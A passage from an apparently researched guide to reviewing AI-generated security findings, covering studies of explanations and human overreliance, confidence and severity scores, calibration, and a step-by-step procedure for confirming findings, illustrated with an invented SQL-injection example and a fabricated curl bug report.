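| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their data support. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which gives it the highest d' in the table. The summary raised acceptance of right answers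 and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the paper's measure of false trust, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

The differences are also small for a study of this size. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by seven points, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large, because each condition had about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided arguments remain promising because they improved accuracy with almost no change in reviewers' overall tendency to accept answers, but this experiment does not show that they work better than a reasoning trace.

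They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points compared with the one-sided explanation, but they also lowered acceptance of right answers by six points. In security review, that second drop would mean reviewers dismiss more real vulnerabilities.

In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The model argued against the answer by listing mistakes that somebody could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or dropping a factor of one half. The equivalent for the invoice finding would be "the application may have a filter that blocks the attack", which applies to nearly every finding and so doesn't help the reviewer judge this one.

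### Code review with an AI that was always right

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations on 34 people who knew some Python, 16 of whom worked as software engineers or developers. Each participant accepted or rejected nine proposed changes to a public collection of Python algorithms, three in each of three conditions. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change.

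| Shown with the change | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 89% | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 77% | 166 seconds |

Only the difference between 67% and 89% remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in time were not significant.

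The AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so a participant who followed every recommendation without reading any code would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the comments helped participants understand the changes or just persuaded them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a follow-up that includes flawed recommendations. They also found an error in the program that assigned changes to conditions, so some of the differences between conditions could come from the changes themselves.

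The participants' written reasons suggest that the most detailed design helped them question the AI's reasoning. Every comment that expressed disagreement with that reasoning or uncertainty about it came from this condition. One participant found the AI's argument plausible, noticed that the recommendation contradicted it, and rejected the recommendation. The AI was right in that case, but reviewers need to be able to notice such contradictions when the AI is wrong.

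### Explanations of security findings

SAFE is a plugin for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA that uses a language model to explain the findings of conventional scanners. Its developers have tested it in several studies. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an early survey in which 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of findings and judged whether each vulnerability was real. For half of the findings they saw a GPT-4 explanation, and for the other half the output of Qodana, a scanner plugin for the same editor.

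The ten people who started with the explanations classified 52% of findings correctly with them and 56% with Qodana. The ten who started with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the explanations and 24% with Qodana. Averaged over both groups, accuracy was 41% with explanations and 40% without. The survey provides no evidence that the explanations improved verdicts, but with 20 people it could easily have missed a useful effect.

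The prototype always filled in the same headings, which sometimes led the model to explain a false finding as if it were real. This problem persisted in the first version of SAFE. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, asked four experienced security trainers to rate its explanations, which GPT-4o had written. The trainers rated 90% of them as good or very good for accuracy and found no invented details. But when the researchers checked the explanations themselves, they found that even those for false findings implied a vulnerability. An explanation can therefore describe each line correctly and still support the wrong conclusion. The study did not measure how the explanations affect decisions, because the trainers rated only the text and gave no verdicts on findings.

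The latest experiment compared that first version with a redesign. The first version sent one prompt to the model and let users choose an explanation for beginner, intermediate or advanced readers. In the redesign, an agent has to look up the scanner's rule and read the code before it writes an explanation. The screen shows a one-sentence summary and four short sections, with a longer account on request. Each step of the data's path has a short explanation and a link to its line of code. The agent explains the scanner's verdict but isn't allowed to reach its own.

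The 24 participants included ten software developers and one security engineer, and 14 of the 24 had never used a security scanner. They worked on findings from an unpublished Java application, so the models were very unlikely to have seen its code in training. Each person had 15 minutes with each version and up to five findings to judge, some real and some false. The researchers varied the order of the versions and the findings paired with each.

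| | Old version | Redesign | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, counting "unsure" as wrong | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Correct proposals for a fix | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |

Johnson and colleagues rightly call their result for verdicts uninformative. Participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, typically two or three per version. Accuracy depended more on the set of findings than on the version, with 41% of verdicts correct on one set and 64% on the other. The paper also gives a single accuracy figure for real and false findings together, which would not show a change in how often participants accepted findings. The improvement in fixes is more encouraging, although it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Both versions showed explanations, so the experiment can't measure the effect of having one.

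It does provide some evidence about showing explanations on request. Of the 16 participants with usage logs, six opened the long account a total of 12 times, and 12 opened the short explanations of individual steps a total of 134 times. Developers who used DeepVulGuard had also complained about long explanations. When people can choose, they seem to prefer a short explanation of one line of code to a long account of the vulnerability.

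### Explanations that show what would change the verdict

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the AI's verdict. For the invoice finding, the explanation could be that the query would be safe if line 8 of `billing/service.py` converted the customer number to an integer. A feature attribution highlights the parts of the input that contributed most to the verdict, such as the words CodeBERT marked in DeepVulGuard.

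*A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN* (Wijekoon and Wiratunga, 2023) compared counterfactual explanations with heat maps on vulnerable Java code. Its participants worked in software or IT and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group of 78 saw a counterfactual that compared the vulnerable code with a safe version, and another group of 68 saw the vulnerable code with a heat map over its words. Every participant worked through three pieces of code of 11 to 33 lines.

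Participants in the counterfactual group said in 66.7% of responses that the explanation had helped them detect the vulnerability, compared with 62.7% in the other group. For finding the lines to change, the figures were 66.2% and 63.2%. With about 200 responses in each group, chance could easily explain differences this small. Wijekoon and Wiratunga also conclude that counterfactuals reduced mental effort on complex code. They inferred this because participants called counterfactuals helpful more often for the two longer pieces of code, but the questionnaire had no question about effort.

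The study can't show whether either explanation leads people to confirm false findings, because all three pieces of code were vulnerable. Participants judged whether the code contained a vulnerability before they saw the explanation, but not afterwards. They chose which lines to change both before and after, and the counterfactual group's answers shifted more towards the right lines. However, the counterfactual showed them a corrected version of the code, so they may have copied the answer without understanding the flaw.

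*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured how accurately 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts about network activity into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Each person judged four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 |
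| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual, with some values the user could change | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence display, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 |

People did significantly better with counterfactuals than with text alone. They did better still when they could open the text on request, but the difference from counterfactuals was not significant. This is the most favorable result for showing explanations on request, but that design also had a confidence display, which the text-only design lacked, so showing the text on request may not have caused the improvement. The paper also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, or analysts from students. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and calls the study's design guidelines preliminary.

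### Professional analysts with and without an AI's verdict

A limited search found no trial that measured professional analysts' errors on code findings with and without explanations. The nearest match is a trial about phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own product on 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Every analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious ones. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written justification. (Another 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent, which helped Bono measure the effect of the order on speed.)

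The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification for the wrong answer. Each analyst received one harmless email that the agent labeled malicious and one malicious email that it labeled harmless. The d' and c values below are approximate because they are calculated from the published group averages.

| Agent's verdict | Group | Malicious emails called malicious | Harmless emails called malicious | d' | c |
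|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Control | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Malicious | With agent | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | −0.64 |
| Not malicious | Control | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Not malicious | With agent | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

When the agent labeled an email harmless, the analysts became much more willing to agree. They raised fewer false alarms but missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group (p = 0.001). Most of the change was in the decision criterion (c), so the agent's output shifted the analysts' threshold for calling an email malicious without making them better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

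A security finding is more like a verdict of "malicious", because it always asserts that something is wrong. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the analysts using it accepted the verdict 54% of the time, and the control group made the same mistake on 48% of comparable emails. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the agent's true effect on this error rate could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 13 percentage points to an increase of about 25.

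The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, because the same people received both. But the analysts deferred to the agent's "harmless" verdicts, which supports the earlier advice to mix a filter's discarded findings into the queue without a label.

### What people say about an explanation and how well they judge

In several of these studies, participants also reported how much they trusted the AI or how helpful they found its explanations. These self-reports are poor evidence that an explanation improved decisions.

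In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding the AI's answer in 83% of responses and the reasoning trace in 56.5%, yet they were slightly more accurate with the trace. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the AI's answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not. This doesn't prove that helpful-looking traces made participants less accurate, since the wrong answers may have come with less readable traces. But a team that selects explanations by their helpfulness ratings may end up selecting the persuasive ones.

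In the code-review experiment, trust rose with the amount of explanation, from 3.41 out of 5 for the recommendation alone to 3.77 with comments and 3.99 with both comments and highlighted explanations. Agreement with the AI was highest when reviewers saw comments but no highlighted explanations. In the early SAFE survey, people rated GPT-4's explanations 4.24 out of 6 and Qodana's output 3.45, although they judged findings about equally well with both.

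The SAFE redesign scored higher on a standard usability questionnaire (85.0 out of 100, compared with 77.3), but trust in its assessments rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, participants said that links to the code made findings easier to locate and understand, but two said the links did not make the assessment more believable. That is a good outcome, because reviewers should trust the code more than the tool. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

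Rajhans reports a "trust calibration" score that ranged from 54 for the confidence display to 78 for text on request. Trust is well calibrated when people trust the AI where it is right and distrust it where it is wrong. But the score came from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so it measures how much people trusted each design, not how well calibrated their trust was.

### Does the cost of checking explain the results?

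*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a possible reason why explanations help only sometimes. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

For a reviewer who would otherwise confirm a finding, the idea can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the reviewer's belief that the finding is real, L the time lost to a false confirmation, and t the time a check takes. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth doing when

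(1 − p) × L > t

An explanation that links to the relevant code can encourage reviewers to check a finding, but its fluent prose can discourage them by making the finding more believable. Suppose a needless fix takes four hours and a reviewer is 90% sure that the finding is real. Confirming it without checking then wastes 24 minutes on average, so the reviewer will skip a check that takes 30 minutes. Links to every relevant line might cut the check to ten minutes and make it worthwhile. But if fluent text also makes the reviewer 97% sure, the expected waste falls to about seven minutes, and even the ten-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

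One way to test this account is to compare people who find checking easy with people who can't do it. Before each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve the problem, and reported accuracy for each level of familiarity.

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
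| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

The pattern partly fits the account. People who already knew the answer gained nothing from an explanation, and most explanations helped considerably where a check was possible but slow. But they also helped people who said they could not solve the problem at all, by between 5 and 12 points, and an explanation shouldn't help anyone who can't check it. Perhaps some of these people could still spot a bad step. The top row also rests on few answers, possibly only 13, with eight right (61.5%).

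That row is also the only part of the experiment that resembles a verdict-first design, because participants who said they knew the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's. Their high accuracy isn't evidence that the design works, because they differed from the other participants in what they knew.

The account fits the other experiments less well. In the code-review study, explanations attached to highlighted code should have made checking easier, but participants agreed with a correct AI less often than when they saw comments alone, though not significantly so. The explanations added an average of 473 words to 320 words of comments, and the extra text may have cancelled the benefit. In Rajhans's study, counterfactuals took longer than plain text and led to more correct decisions. This result fits the idea behind cognitive forcing better, because the design that required more work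 also made people more accurate.

The phishing trial also gave analysts equal reason to check malicious and harmless verdicts. Bono told them that 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, and awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. Accepting a malicious verdict unchecked therefore lost an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points, and accepting a harmless verdict lost 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. The same files were available for every email, so checking should have taken about the same effort. Yet analysts deferred much more to the harmless verdicts. They may have considered only the 95% accuracy and ignored the points, although one reversed verdict of each kind per analyst is too little data to be sure.

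An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, also supports this account. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A source gives the reader something to check, as a link to a line of code does. The effort needed to check an answer is therefore a useful guide to what an explanation should contain, but it doesn't explain all the conflicting results, and none of these studies measured it directly for security findings.

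### An explanation panel for the invoice finding

None of the experiments tested the following panel. It combines the parts that seem most likely to help reviewers check the finding and leaves out general prose about SQL injection.

> **Claim:** An outsider can add commands to the query on line 43 of `billing/invoices.py`.
>
> **Evidence for**
> - `shop/web.py`, line 19, reads the customer number from the web address.
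> - `billing/service.py`, line 8, removes only the spaces at either end.
> - `billing/invoices.py`, line 43, joins the number to the query.
>
> **Evidence against:** None found in these three functions.
>
> **Not checked:** Filters that run before `invoice_page`.
>
> **The finding would be false if** such a filter rejected everything except digits.
>
> *Show the full explanation*

Each piece of evidence for or against the finding should link to the line of code it cites, as the steps of the path do. If the model finds no evidence against the finding, the panel should show that, rather than list mistakes the model might have made, because such a list would make reviewers doubt real findings as much as false ones. Gaps in the search belong under "Not checked", so that reviewers don't mistake them for evidence that the code is safe.

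The last line before the button is a counterfactual that shows the reviewer what to look for next. The finding is false if the reviewer finds a filter that allows only digits, but it may still be real if the filter only shortens long inputs.

The panel leaves open whether to ask reviewers for a verdict before showing them the explanation. The case for doing so is strongest when the explanation contains little that a reviewer can check, since it can then do little except persuade. For the invoice finding, hiding the three linked lines would mostly make the reviewer search for them.

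## Showing confidence and severity scores

Many tools show a confidence score and a severity score next to the explanation. A reviewer needs the confidence score to decide how closely to investigate and the severity score to judge how much a mistake would matter, so a tool should not merge them into one number.

### Two findings with the same merged score

Suppose a tool multiplies the two scores into a priority from 0 to 10. Here are two invented findings from the web shop.

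| Finding | Confidence | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider may be able to run commands on the payment server | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| An error page reveals which version of the server software the shop uses | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

The two findings have equal priority but need different work. For the payment server, the reviewer has to trace the code to find out whether the attack is possible. The error page almost certainly does what the finding claims, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it is worth changing.

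If priority is confidence multiplied by severity, a possible payment flaw with 20% confidence and severity 9 scores 1.8, the same as an error page problem with 90% confidence and severity 2. Reviewing the code mostly settles the confidence. After half an hour, the reviewer may know whether the payment flaw exists, and its priority becomes 9 or 0, while the error page's can only become 2 or 0. A reviewer who sees 1.8 for both can't tell that only the payment flaw could turn out to be an emergency.

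### How current products present the scores

GitHub grades the security alerts from its CodeQL scanner as critical, high, medium or low. It bases these grades on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual severity scale, according to GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*. Whoever writes a CodeQL query sets the severity number in it, according to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning* (2021). All alerts from one query therefore get the same grade, whether the affected database holds credit card numbers or nothing sensitive.

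Anthropic's hosted Claude Security service rates the severity of each finding individually, using the project's threat model. SQL injection behind a login is rated high if the attacker can read and change data, and medium if it exposes only a few non-sensitive fields. The service's list of fields doesn't include a confidence score. The plugin version has one, which Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* lists separately from severity.

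Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, reports how critical a finding is and whether the system reproduced it in an isolated container. If the attempt fails, the finding stays "unvalidated" and includes a log of what the system tried, according to OpenAI's *FAQ*. The reviewer can check a reproduction, which is an advantage over a bare probability. However, an unvalidated finding may still be real.

When a user changes a finding's criticality, Codex Security can use the change to refine its threat model for later scans, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. This is a practical reason to keep confidence and severity scores separate. If a reviewer lowers a finding's severity because she doubts that it is real, the system may wrongly treat that part of the program as less important.

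GitLab, another code-hosting company, uses a score that runs the other way. Its AI estimates how likely a scanner's finding is to be a false positive, so a high score is a reason to dismiss the finding. GitLab's *Detect false positives automatically* divides the scores into three bands:

- 80 to 100%: likely false positive
- 60 to 79%: possible false positive
- under 60%: likely not a false positive

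By these labels, a finding with a 55% chance of being false is "likely not" false. GitLab defines the score both as the chance that a finding is false and as the chance that the AI's assessment is correct. If the AI is 95% sure that a finding is real, the score should be 5% under the first definition and 95% under the second, and only the 5% fits the bands. The score returns to 0 when a user removes the false-positive flag, so a zero can also result from a person's decision. DeepVulGuard's users were confused even by a score that ran in the expected direction, so reviewers here seem to need at least a label such as "chance that this finding is false".

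### Calibration and the Brier score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often findings turn out to be real. About 70% of the findings scored 70% should be real, and the same should hold at every other score. Checking this takes many findings, because even with perfect calibration, 100 findings scored 70% could easily include from 61 to 79 real ones.

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from the outcomes. For N findings it is

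Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one. Lower is better.

| Finding | Stated probability p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.91, so the Brier score is 0.91/5, or about 0.18. A tool that gave every finding 50% confidence would score 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

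The Brier score depends on more than calibration. Three of the five findings are real, so a tool that gave each of them 60% would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but it wouldn't help analysts choose which to review first. The score also depends on the base rate. If 13% of findings are real, a tool can get 0.11 just by giving every finding 13%. A Brier score of 0.15 is therefore good when half the findings are real and poor when 13% are.

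### Claude and a random forest on Java warnings

In *Beyond the Noise*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ning (2026) compared Claude models with a random forest, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The models estimated the probability that a warning from a conventional scanner was actionable, meaning that developers would change the code because of it. The warnings came from 102 Java projects. A warning counted as actionable if it disappeared after developers edited the code around it.

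Most of these warnings are probably not security findings. The two scanners, PMD and SpotBugs, have a security category, but they also report unused variables, slow code and poor style.

Ning tested the random forest and Claude Opus 4.6 on 50,000 warnings, about half of them actionable. The last two rows of the table are calculated for comparison.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
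| Random forest | 0.155 |
| Opus 4.6, no example in the prompt | 0.324 |
| Opus 4.6, one example in the prompt | 0.313 |
| 50% for every warning | 0.25 |
| 13% for every warning | 0.387 |

Ning concludes that the Claude models are overconfident and that their probabilities are worse than chance. The last row gives reason to doubt this conclusion. Only about 13% of warnings in the full dataset are actionable, but Ning balanced the test set. The random forest was trained on data with the same balance, while the prompt gave Claude no base rate. Anyone who knew the real rate and assigned every warning a 13% probability would have scored worse than Claude, so the balancing may explain part of Claude's poor result.

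It doesn't explain why Claude was also bad at ranking the warnings. The area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranked actionable warnings above the rest, was 0.60. A random order would get about 0.50 on this test set, and the random forest got 0.87.

But Claude saw only the flagged code and two lines on either side, and it had to answer with a single number and no reasoning. The random forest had an advantage because its training and test data included warnings from the same projects. Its most useful input was the time between one version of the program and the next, which Ning calls the age of a warning. That input may be less useful outside this dataset. The experiment shows that a language model's number can be badly wrong when a tool simply asks for one. We can infer little from it about the scores of an agent that has read the whole repository and tried the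 attack.

### When a review pays

Suppose a review costs $75 and a missed vulnerability costs $5,000. If the review always reaches the right verdict, it saves p × $5,000 on average, so it pays whenever

p > 75 / 5,000 = 1.5%

If the reviewer catches only 90% of real vulnerabilities, the threshold rises to about 1.7%. Severity changes the threshold much more, so using a single confidence cutoff for the whole queue is a mistake.

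| Cost of missing the vulnerability | Review pays above |
|---|---|
| $500 | 15% |
| $5,000 | 1.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.15% |

GitLab automatically analyses only critical- and high-severity findings. If a missed vulnerability costs $5,000, a team should dismiss a finding without reading it only when the chance that it is false exceeds 98.5%. GitLab's top confidence band starts at 80%, well below that threshold.

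A threshold this low is only useful if the lowest scores are calibrated. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 findings a score of 1%, which is below the threshold, so the team skips them and saves $75,000 in reviews. If the scores are right, ten of the findings are real and the team loses $50,000, which is less than the reviews would have cost. If 10% are real, the team misses 100 vulnerabilities and loses $500,000, leaving it $425,000 worse off than if it had paid for the reviews.

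This error barely changes the Brier score. For findings that are real 10% of the time, an accurate score of 10% gives a Brier score of 0.090, and a score of 1% gives 0.098. A team that wants to skip findings therefore has to check the lowest-scored ones separately. Reviewing 50 of the 1,000 at random would cost $3,750. If 10% were real, the chance of finding none would be about 0.5%. Showing that skipping is safe takes more reviews. The team would need about 200 with no real findings to be 95% confident that the true share is below 1.5%.

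### Ordering the queue

A reviewer who can't get through the whole queue should start with the findings where review prevents the most expected harm per hour. This is the probability that the finding is real, multiplied by the harm from missing it and divided by the hours the review takes. The tool first has to convert severity scores into estimates of harm, because a flaw scored 9 isn't necessarily 4.5 times as harmful as one scored 2.

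In the web shop, suppose an attack on the payment server would cost $50,000 and the leaked version number would cost $500. The expected losses are then $10,000 and $450, although both findings had a priority of 1.8. If the payment finding takes half an hour to review and the version number finding takes two minutes, the reviews prevent $20,000 and $13,500 of expected harm per hour. The payment finding still ranks first, but the version number finding is close behind because it takes so little time to review.

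When a team cannot review every finding, ranking them by score filters out the lowest-ranked ones. If the team receives 100 findings a week and reviews the top 60, new arrivals keep overtaking the ones left over, and nobody ever reads those at the bottom, although they still look open. The team also cannot find out whether its low scores are wrong, because it only learns the outcomes of high-ranked findings.

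The simplest remedy is for analysts to review a random sample of the unread findings, as they would with findings a filter discards. Using six of the 60 weekly review slots for this would give 60 reviews in ten weeks, enough to notice if one in ten unread findings were real. The screen should also show how many findings nobody has opened, how old the oldest is, and how many are critical.

### Whether a visible score sways the verdict

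Ning also studied 15 professionals at the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software quality. They were seven software engineers, seven technical or security consultants, and one researcher. Each judged 14 warnings, half of them shown with a probability score. Ning had given high scores to two warnings considered not actionable, as traps. Nine of the 15 participants accepted the trap scored 98%, and five accepted the one scored 75%.

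Ning takes this as evidence that very high scores override people's judgement. One participant did accept the 98% warning immediately and called it obvious. But the traps were different warnings, and one may have been more convincing regardless of its score. Six people fell only for the 98% trap and two only for the 75% trap. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Everyone saw the scores on these warnings, so we don't know how many people would have accepted them without a score.

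Ning did not test real warnings with low scores, and acknowledges noticing this too late. Such warnings are the more dangerous case in security review, because a reviewer who trusts the low score dismisses a real vulnerability. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts deferred to the agent most when it labeled an email harmless, which gives some reason for concern.

The participants also gave the lowest score at which they would skip a manual check under a tight deadline. Nine said 75 to 95%, three said 40 or 50%, and three would never skip the check. These answers can't be averaged, because people understood the question differently. Those who gave high scores apparently meant that they would accept a warning unchecked, while the person who answered 40% meant that they would ignore any warning scored 40% or lower. Ten of the 15 indicated they would be stricter with security, and some would never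 skip a check there.

When the 15 participants were asked what they needed to validate a score, 14 rated the code as very important and one rated it as important. Twelve rated CVSS severity as important or very important. Most dismissed the warning's age, though it was the random forest's best predictor. Even the three who found the scores somewhat unhelpful for reaching a verdict thought the scores would help them decide what to review first. One participant who rejected the 98% trap said the model might well have found what it was looking for, "but that doesn't mean that we should care about it".

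When a confidence score influences reviewers, their verdicts can make it look better calibrated than it is. Suppose 80% of the findings scored at 98% confidence are real. If reviewers confirm all of the real findings and, swayed by the high score, half of the false ones, the team's records will show that 90% were real. To measure calibration, the team needs verdicts from reviewers who did not see the score.

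### A display for the two scores

For the invoice finding, the display could look like this, with invented figures:

> **Harm if real:** High. Anyone on the internet could read other customers' invoices.
>
> **Chance it is real:** About 70%. Of the last 200 findings with a similar model score, reviewers who had not seen the score judged 142 to be real.
>
> **Attack reproduced:** Not attempted.

The reviewer needs to know how often the tool's similar findings have proved real, so the display should show that rate instead of the model's own confidence score, such as 85%. Until a team has enough verdicts to calculate the rate, the display should show "not yet measured" rather than a precise percentage. The reviewer should be able to change the severity grade without changing the estimated chance that the finding is real. The reason for the grade should appear beside it so she can see what to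 correct.

The tool can sort the queue by confidence score but hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict, as in the verdict-first design for explanations. Ning's participants saw the score from the start, so the study didn't test whether delaying it improves verdicts.

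## Confirming or rejecting a finding, step by step

After reading a finding's type, path, explanation and scores, the reviewer still has to confirm or reject it. The procedure below starts with the quickest checks, so that rejecting a false finding takes as little work as possible. It is based on the reasons findings turned out to be false and on rules published by curl, GitHub and other organisations. None of the experiments described so far tested such a procedure.

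| Step | What the screen should supply | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the cited code exists | The cited lines in the scanned, current and deployed versions | Reject if no supported version contains the code. |
| 2. Restate the claim as conditions | The conditions for this vulnerability type, with names from the code filled in | Ask for more evidence if the claim is too vague to restate. |
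| 3. Check who controls the input | Every known route to the line, and where its data comes from | Reject if no outsider controls the input on any route. |
| 4. Look for existing checks | The code of each check, and the settings of the deployed program | Reject if a check blocks every route an outsider can use. |
| 5. Run a safe test | An isolated copy of the program with invented data | If the test fails, return to steps 3 and 4 to find out why. |
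| 6. Judge the impact | The relevant part of the threat model and the documentation | Record a bug without security impact if the attacker gains nothing. |
| 7. Record the verdict | A form with reason codes | Close the finding once the form names the evidence. |

The example is a second database query in the invented web shop, this time for orders.

```python
# shop/orders.py
 9  def order_page(request):
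10      number = int(request.args["order"])
11      return render(find_order(str(number)))

# jobs/reminders.py
14  for number in unpaid_orders():
15      send_reminder(find_order(number))

# shop/export.py
21  def export_page(request):
22      number = request.args["order"]
23      return to_csv(find_order(number))

# billing/orders.py
30  def find_order(number):
31      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + number)
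```

The tool reports SQL injection on line 31 of `billing/orders.py`. According to its explanation, `order_page` takes the order number from the web address and passes it to the query unchecked, so an attacker can read other customers' orders. The finding shows only this route.

### Does the cited code exist?

The reviewer searches the current version of the code for the function and the quoted line. A line that has moved is no reason to reject the finding. The deployed version matters most. If a developer fixed line 31 this morning but the live shop still runs last week's release, attackers can still exploit the vulnerability.

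If the tool records which version it scanned, the review screen can show whether the code has changed since then. Anthropic's plugin saves a file with each report that identifies the commit and notes whether the scan included uncommitted changes. When a user asks for patches, the plugin skips findings whose code has changed since the scan and offers a new scan. A review queue should keep these findings and show the old and new lines side by side, because the edited code may still contain the flaw.

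This first step would have exposed one of the best-known false reports to curl. In May 2025, a reporter using the name evilginx claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025) that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of data depend on each other. The report included a patch for building the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and a debugger session ending in a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. It also gave the contents of a processor register, supposedly overwritten with the attacker's data.

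Stenberg dissected this report in his October talk. Everything in it was fabricated, including the function and the register contents. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg thought the report looked legitimate and wasted far too much time on it. curl closed it as not applicable. Stenberg wrote that it had pushed him "over the limit" and announced that curl would ban people who submitted such reports (*Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities*, 2025).

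A search for the function name takes a minute. It has to include the code of ngtcp2, a library curl can use for HTTP/3, because the function name begins with the library's name. The report also contained smaller clues. It introduced the crash as "Expected Output", which is a prediction rather than a record. Its patch identified two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like placeholders.

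Debugger output in a report is part of the claim. It becomes evidence only when the reviewer, or a machine the team controls, gets the same output from the real program.

A wrong function name alone doesn't justify a rejection, since models can misdescribe real flaws too. If the function doesn't exist but the quoted line does, the reviewer should continue the review from that line. If neither exists in the program or its libraries, the reviewer can stop reviewing the finding.

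### Finding one route that meets every condition

The order finding passes the first step, so the reviewer restates it as conditions. (If the tool hides the explanation until a first verdict, the type and location are enough for this.)

1. Line 31 joins `number` to the text of the query.
2. An outsider chooses `number`.
3. Nothing on the way makes the outsider's text harmless.
4. The attack works in the deployed shop and gives the outsider something they should not have.

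Line 31 clearly meets the first condition. The second and third must both hold on the same route. An outsider chooses the number on the order page, and nothing checks the number in the reminder job. A reviewer who assesses the two conditions separately could find both true and confirm the finding, even if those were the only two callers and neither was open to attack.

| Route to line 31 | Does an outsider choose the number? | Is it unchecked? | Open to attack? |
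|---|---|---|---|
| Order page | Yes | No, line 10 converts it | No |
| Reminder job | No, it comes from the shop's records | Yes | No |
| Export page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To show that an outsider controls the input, the reviewer needs the line where outside text enters the program and an unbroken path from there to the query. In the reminder job, customers can't choose the order numbers because the database assigns them. Knowing only that the numbers come from the shop's own records wouldn't rule out outside control, because records can contain text that a customer typed months ago.

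Line 10 converts the order number on the order page to an integer. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, confirms that converting input to a number before adding it to a query makes the input safe. The explanation's claim that the input is unchecked is therefore false, and the only attack route in the finding does not work.

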